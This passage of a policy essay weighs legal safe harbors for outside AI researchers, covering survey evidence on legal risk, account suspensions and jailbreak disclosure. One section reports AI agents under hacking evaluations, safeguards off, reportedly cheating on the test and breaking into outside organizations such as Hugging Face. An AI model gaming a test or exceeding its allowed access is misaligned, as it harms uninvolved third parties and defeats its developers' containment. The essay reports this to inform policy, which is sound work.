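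Auditors and uninvited researchers also look for different things. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, internal records and unreleased models, which no outsider could do. In return, auditors accept confidentiality, work to an agreed scope and often depend on the company for their fee. An uninvited researcher sees only the product, but she chooses her own question and can publish an answer the company dislikes. Thousands of such researchers, working in different languages and professions, will try things that no audit plan includes.

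Audits could still help researchers indirectly. If a company claims to have a safe harbor, an auditor could examine a sample of suspended accounts and report whether the company honored it. Outsiders can't check this because they don't see unpublicized suspensions. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits, and they suggest training academics for the work. Some researchers could participate this way, but they would be members of an audit team with an auditor's obligations.

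### How the proposals compare

| Question | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Brundage and colleagues | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Anyone who follows the rules, though people at recognized institutions could protect their accounts more easily | Anyone testing an adopting company's AI system | Researchers and auditors | Evaluators the company selects |
| For what conduct? | Looking for any flaw, including forbidden outputs | Looking for flaws, vulnerabilities or unintended outcomes | Good-faith safety testing and auditing | Testing for systemic risks |
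| Against what? | Civil suits by the company and account penalties | Legal action by the company and reports to authorities | Legal liability and loss of access | Legal and technical retaliation |
| When may she publish? | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | The clause sets no rule | After responsible disclosure, with no fixed period | Normally within 30 business days |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | Ideally both sides together | An open question | The measure names nobody |
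| What happens in a dispute? | Appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer | Both sides look to best practices | She must show that she met the conditions | The measure provides no appeal |

### A student finds a leak

Suppose a graduate student is studying what chatbots retain from their training. Using her own paid account, she asks a chatbot a series of odd questions, and it gives her a stranger's home address and phone number. She reports this to the company that afternoon. Two days later, the company's software flags her questions as an attempt to extract personal data, and the company suspends her account. She also loses access to a second project that her thesis depends on.

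Under the 2024 proposal, the researcher should get her account back, because the company would have promised to reinstate good-faith researchers and she reported the flaw at once. If her university had registered the project and listed personal data among its topics, staff would see that her questions matched the registration and might never suspend her. Without a registration, they could suspend her, and she would have to rely on the appeal.

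Her protection would also depend on what she did after the first answer. A careful student would want to repeat the question, because one answer might be made up or a fluke, and the company will ask how often the leak occurs. But the proposal requires her to stop testing as soon as she sees someone else's data, so asking another hundred times before reporting would strengthen her evidence but weaken her claim to protection. The rule makes sense for a database, where one stolen record proves the flaw, but for a chatbot it would be better to let her repeat the test on her own details or those of volunteers.

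If the company has adopted HackerOne's clause and the chatbot is within the program, the company can't sue her for asking forbidden questions or report her to the police. She is also well placed to contest a claim that she caused a data breach, because the company authorized her research. But the clause doesn't clearly entitle her to the account. She can argue that the company waived the terms it is now enforcing, and HackerOne's guidance supports her in asking for a discussion. If the company still refuses her access, she can't finish her thesis, even though the clause protects her from a lawsuit.

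The safe harbor in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover both the suspension and any lawsuit if she could show that she had disclosed the leak responsibly and kept no personal data. A log of her questions and proof that she reported the leak promptly would be good evidence. Her options would then depend on who had adopted the safe harbor. Under a statute, she might be able to ask a court or a regulator to restore her access. If the company had only written the safe harbor into its own policy, she would probably have to appeal to the same support team that suspended her.

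## Whether AI researchers need a safe harbor

The argument for a safe harbor depends on the premise that fear of legal trouble deters useful research. Opponents have long replied that nobody has proved this. In the 2015 copyright rulemaking, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that researchers had offered very little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred anyone from testing a product. The Register of Copyrights reached a similar view about AI research in 2024. Since 2015, several groups have tried to gather such evidence for security research, with more success than either side usually admits.

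### How far legal risk deters security researchers

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, reports a survey of people who look for flaws, intended to answer the trade group's objection. The team invited 1,369 people who had posted to public mailing lists about vulnerabilities, and 110 completed enough of the survey to count. The invitation mentioned "challenges" but not the law. Respondents rated five possible reasons for having passed over a target. Four were decoys, such as a lack of computing equipment, and the fifth was concern about legal challenges.

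More than 38 percent of respondents agreed that legal concerns had made them leave a target alone. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with that reason as with the decoy reasons. One wrote of having "sat on a vuln for a decade." Twenty-two percent had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court. About half had feared legal action at some point, but nearly a third of those said legal concerns had never made them drop a target.

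The results include only 8 percent of the people invited, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to finish the survey. On the other hand, people who gave up security research after receiving a lawyer's letter would probably not have been posting to the lists. The figures also predate *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, so the risk of prosecution has probably fallen since.

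Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested whether researchers could get permission in advance. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer products, asking each for permission to test one product. Fifteen agreed, but four of those wanted editorial control over what the researcher published. Excluding companies that may not have seen the request and exchanges that the team broke off, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. With two people in each group, some of the gap may reflect who they were, but it suggests that permission is hardest to get for the people with the least legal help. Recruiting the four was difficult because some researchers who had agreed to take part withdrew for fear of retribution from companies.

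Another survey, conducted in 2016 by a working group that the NTIA convened, asked about reporting flaws rather than finding them. Of the 414 researchers who responded, six in ten worried that a private report could bring legal trouble, but 92 percent reported flaws privately anyway, according to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*. The group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se," though it might change how people disclosed a flaw. NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Security Disclosure* emphasizes that most researchers still feared legal repercussions. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but the respondents were volunteers, since anyone could follow the public links to the survey in posts such as Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016).

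*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the best source on how fear affects a project, which percentages don't explain. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents spanning more than thirty years, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. The interviews took 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a disclose.io post about the study.

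Researchers described abandoning projects, withdrawing talks and keeping flaws secret. Three who had kept collections of unreported flaws said that people had offered them "life-changing money" for the flaws and their silence. When deterrence keeps such flaws secret, the public loses the research, the flaws stay unfixed, and the people who know about them become targets for bribery or theft.

In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), participants named contract law far more often than any other legal risk, because ordinary research often breaks a product's terms of service. The CFAA and Section 1201 came next, followed by defamation. One lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company drop its threat. If that is typical, many threats are legally weak and work mainly on people who have no lawyer.

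The study can't show how common any of this is. In the recruitment post *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park asked for both good and bad experiences, but only from people who had thought seriously about legal risk. That is a sensible way to learn how the risk affects people, but it leaves out everyone who never worried about it. Pisaniello and colleagues say their data don't support numerical comparisons.

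The newest survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker 2026), has a similar weakness. It was advertised as a survey about threats, so people who had received them had more reason to answer. *Under Pressure* covers 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Just over half of the researchers had received a legal threat, more than twice the 2017 rate. (A separate figure of 69 percent, for researchers and journalists together, includes threats to their employers.) The survey is more informative about how people responded to legal threats. Among respondents who received one, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Forty-four percent of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work, though this included threats from criminals.

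disclose.io's archive offers cases that anyone can check. *Research Threats* lists 75 confirmed incidents since 2000. In one, four students told the Maltese company FreeHour about flaws in its timetable app, gave it 90 days and asked whether it would pay a bounty. Police searched the homes of three of them and strip-searched them. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf, who had told a television station how much personal data criminals had stolen from the city. It used claims such as invasion of privacy and negligence, which the federal charging policy does not affect.

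The archive of threats can't show how many people stopped work without being threatened, and it also misses some threats. In February 2026, disclose.io's own blog, *Running With Scissors*, mentioned a threat to prosecute a researcher who had found children's data exposed, but the archive has no entry between July 2024 and May 2026.

This evidence suggests that legal risk has changed the choices of a substantial minority of security researchers, sometimes in ways that harmed the public, but that most have continued their work.

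### What is known about AI research

No AI company is known to have sued a good-faith researcher for testing its model, and none of the 75 incidents in disclose.io's archive concerns such testing. A lawsuit would be hard to hide, so this is fairly good evidence that suits are at least rare, but a threatening letter could easily stay private.

The known legal threats are few and ambiguous, such as Midjourney's warning to copyright infringers. There is better evidence that companies have suspended researchers' accounts, though Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details.

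Nobody has compiled a list of AI projects that researchers abandoned for legal reasons. The closest comparison is with social media. Longpre and colleagues cite a news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue. X did sue one of its critics, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Musk also controls the developer of the Grok models, and researchers may worry that it will sue its critics too, although it hasn't done so yet.

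Some researchers never start testing. The Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed twenty security researchers about how they handle risk, recruiting some through earlier participants, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reports that some of them avoided any product that required them to accept terms of service. All closed AI models require this, so researchers with that habit would leave no suspended accounts or threatening letters to count.

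Academics have published many studies of jailbreaks in named commercial models, and the companies have sometimes thanked them. A skeptic can fairly say that legal risk hasn't stopped this research. But published papers come only from the people who went ahead, so they can't show which models or questions others avoided.

AI researchers' fear of lawsuits is based mostly on contract terms and on what has happened outside AI. Researchers have actually lost accounts, but nobody outside the companies knows how often. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many suspended users said they were doing research, and how many of those users got their accounts back.

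### Where AI differs from software

Even if AI researchers face a real problem, the solutions that worked for software may not suit it. AI companies have some good arguments on this question, though these support different conclusions.

#### The company owns the computers

A researcher who overloads a chatbot ties up machines that the company pays for and other customers need, whereas if she breaks her own router, only she bears the loss. Companies can also point out that security researchers never won a general right to test other people's servers.

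That is a good argument against copying the router exemption, but a weaker one for making everyone ask first, because asking works badly. Independent researchers got permission from 2 of 20 companies in the 2017 experiment, and Anthropic doesn't explain how to get its permission for a jailbreak. A researcher with a paid account also pays for her prompts, and a limit on volume protects other customers whatever she is studying. Ownership justifies such limits, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide what researchers study.

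#### A researcher's prompts look like an abuser's

Software security researchers and attackers can also send identical inputs, but they usually act differently afterward, when the researcher reports the flaw and the attacker steals the data. With some chatbot requests, the answer itself does the damage. If a company waits to see what a user does with instructions for making a pathogen, it has already provided them.

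Appeals don't fully solve the problem of companies suspending researchers, because genuine researchers are probably a tiny share of the people a company suspends. Suppose it suspends 10,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to researchers, and everyone appeals, claiming to do research. A reviewer who recognizes 90 percent of the researchers and wrongly believes only 2 percent of the others will reinstate 45 researchers and 199 other people.

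The numbers are invented, and most abusers wouldn't bother to appeal, but the example shows why a company can't simply take people at their word. The harm from mistakes depends on the topic. Reinstating 199 people who wanted insults or song lyrics does little harm, but reinstating 199 who wanted help with a weapon is a serious failure. A company could therefore grant appeals readily when they concern bias or copied text, and require registration or prior vetting for the most dangerous subjects.

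None of this is a reason to refuse a legal safe harbor, because a company doesn't have to decide quickly whether to sue.

#### A published flaw may have no fix

The usual 90-day wait before publication does little to protect users if the company can't fix the flaw. Daniel Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a Wired report that the White House wanted Fable made completely resistant to jailbreaks and that security experts considered this impossible. If the experts are right, publishing a technique may help attackers for as long as people use the model.

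Keeping jailbreaks secret may not make models much safer, though. According to *Running With Scissors*, Britain's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across cyberattack requests within hours of getting access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's staff are unusually skilled, so most criminals would need longer, but capable ones can find jailbreaks without published research. A hospital choosing a chatbot also has good reason to want to know if the chatbot's safeguards fail.

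A researcher can often serve both interests by publishing how frequently a safeguard fails and on what kinds of requests, while giving the working prompts only to the company. A safe harbor could require this for dangerous topics. The lack of a fix is a reason to publish carefully, but it has little bearing on whether she should be allowed to test.

#### People disagree about harm

Almost everyone agrees that a stranger shouldn't be able to read a customer's messages, but there is much less agreement on whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is biased. A company may worry that a promise covering all "harmful outputs" would protect people who provoke offensive answers for publicity, or competitors looking for embarrassing screenshots.

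Security is less clear-cut than this contrast implies, as curl's mislabeled reports show. More importantly, a safe harbor doesn't need to settle which outputs are harmful. The Justice Department's policy can protect someone who looks for a security flaw and finds nothing, because protection depends on the purpose and manner of the test. An AI safe harbor could work the same way. The competitor with the screenshot would then have a hard time showing that she had designed her test to make anyone safer. A company's usage policy also already lists many of the outputs it considers harmful enough to forbid.

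The disagreement creates one legal risk that the software precedents handle poorly. A company that thinks a finding of bias is false might sue for defamation. A promise not to sue over hacking, copyright or terms of service wouldn't stop that suit. The EU code's ban on retaliation over publications might, but only for evaluators the company has selected.

#### The test may create illegal material

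Someone who tests an image generator could create illegal files, not just find existing ones as a software tester might, and a company can't exempt her from criminal law.

The companies are right that a general safe harbor should not cover testing for sexual images of children. It should leave that testing to organizations that a government has authorized, as Britain proposed in 2025. That exception doesn't justify withholding protection from research on bias or data leaks, although some countries' hate speech laws could still put testers at legal risk.

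### When AI agents do the testing

These arguments assume that a person decides what to test. In July 2026, AI models being tested at two leading companies broke into the systems of organizations not involved in the tests.

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had got into its internal systems and taken more than 17,000 recorded actions. Five days later, according to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, with the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. According to Hugging Face, the models were trying to cheat on the test. Within days Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached three organizations during its own evaluations.

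Hugging Face's staff then tried to use commercial models to help analyze records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked work with attack code. Security researchers often meet the same obstacle. The staff instead ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

#### Who is responsible

OpenAI and Anthropic were doing legitimate research to measure a danger, but that doesn't make up for poor containment. Their tests harmed outsiders, so their precautions were inadequate, even if they had seemed reasonable beforehand.

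Most safe harbors wouldn't help an independent researcher whose agent did the same thing. The AI company's promise wouldn't bind Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to it. The Justice Department might decline to prosecute if she had planned carefully, but Hugging Face could still sue. It should be able to, because it had no part in the experiment and had to deal with the damage.

*Policy Pulse* points out that disclosure programs usually ask whether a tester had permission to test a system, which doesn't help much when an agent was allowed to test one system and improvised its way into another. It is more useful to ask who set the agent's task, chose its safeguards and controlled its connections to the outside world. In July, the developers did all three. A researcher who runs an agent from her own computer does most of these things, and should be responsible for where it goes. If she uses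 an ordinary account to test an agent on a company's servers, she can't inspect the barriers around it, so the company should bear more of the responsibility if a reasonable test gets past them.

After the Hugging Face incident, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended running tests of this kind with no outgoing connection and no live credentials. It also recommended monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step of the escape had seemed unremarkable on its own. These recommendations would make the phrase "designed to avoid harm" more definite for agents. They would be expensive for a hobbyist, so they should apply to tests of hacking ability and not to a program that asks a chatbot ten thousand questions about careers.

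Courts may soon have to decide some of this. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, while Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. In November four nonprofits accused five AI developers of unfair competition under California law. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July break-in until days afterward. It also alleges later incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

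Two days after OpenAI's acknowledgment, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. As *Policy Pulse* describes it, the bill offers nothing to outside testers.

#### What the incidents mean for outside testing

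Opponents of a safe harbor can argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't contain their own tests, outsiders shouldn't run similar ones. This argument is persuasive for models with their safeguards removed, and it supports vetting the people who get access to them. It barely applies to ordinary accounts, which come with the safeguards on.

Independent researchers did not cause any of the July break-ins either. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, so the public first learned of the failure from an outsider. The break-ins are therefore a poor argument for less outside scrutiny of the companies.

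### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What it could remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | Prosecutions and civil suits, including suits by third parties; suspensions, if legislators forbid them | The cost of proving that she qualifies; other countries' laws |
| A prosecutors' policy that names AI research | Most of the risk of federal charges | Private suits, state charges and suspensions |
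| A company promise | That company's lawsuits; suspensions, if the promise covers them | Prosecutions, other people's lawsuits and the company's power to change its policy |
| Mandated access | Refusals and suspensions for evaluators who qualify | The same problems for everyone else |
| No change | Nothing | Suspensions and uncertainty about contracts |

The case for doing nothing is stronger than advocates of a safe harbor usually concede. No AI company is known to have sued a good-faith tester, and the Register of Copyrights thinks Section 1201 probably doesn't reach ordinary prompts. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) says that researchers understand the risks under the CFAA and the DMCA better than they used to, and that some of those risks have shrunk considerably. A badly drafted safe harbor might even imply that anyone outside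 it is breaking the law. But doing nothing would not address the best-documented harm, which is that researchers lose their accounts.

Broadening the charging policy would take little effort and would settle some doubts about whether it covers bias research, but it would address the danger that AI researchers have the least evidence of facing. Xiao and Sellars also warn that researchers have paid too little attention to fraud law, which could matter to someone who invents identities to test a system. The present policy covers only CFAA charges, so adding AI research without also adding fraud would not reduce that risk.

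A company that has no plans to sue anyone gives up very little by promising not to. The promise still helps researchers, because a legal threat can work even if no lawsuit follows. A student with a written promise is in a better position to ignore a threatening letter, much as Park and Thomas's interviewees found that a lawyer's reply could end the matter. Legal defense funds can provide some of the same help without any company's consent, but neither a fund nor a promise not to sue restores a researcher's suspended account.

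Promising not to suspend researchers would do the most good but also give companies the most trouble, because they would have to review appeals and would sometimes reinstate the wrong person. They could reduce that risk by starting with research on bias, copied text and privacy, where a mistake would do fairly little harm, and by letting someone outside the company decide disputed appeals. They could add more dangerous topics after gaining some experience.

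Mandated access goes further than a safe harbor for the people it covers, because a company that must admit evaluators can't quietly ignore them. But if companies choose the evaluators, they may favor universities and established firms, as the makers of consumer products seem to have done in 2017. A public body could choose more fairly, but no selection process can admit someone who finds a flaw by accident.

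Only a statute could bind third parties, override contracts and protect people the company dislikes. It could also cover laws that safe harbors tend to overlook. Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) lists electronic privacy, export control and trade secret laws among researchers' legal risks, alongside the better-known hacking and copyright laws. Several European countries have protected security research by statute, but it isn't clear that those laws suit chatbots. If Congress acts on AI, it should preserve the legal claims of outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose systems were not part of the test.

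AI researchers therefore have a stronger case for protection from account suspension than for immunity from lawsuits. Companies could offer that protection without waiting for Congress, at least for lower-risk research. If they refuse, or if the outside reviewers find that they routinely suspend careful testers anyway, legislators will have a specific harm to address and better evidence than the Copyright Office had in 2024.
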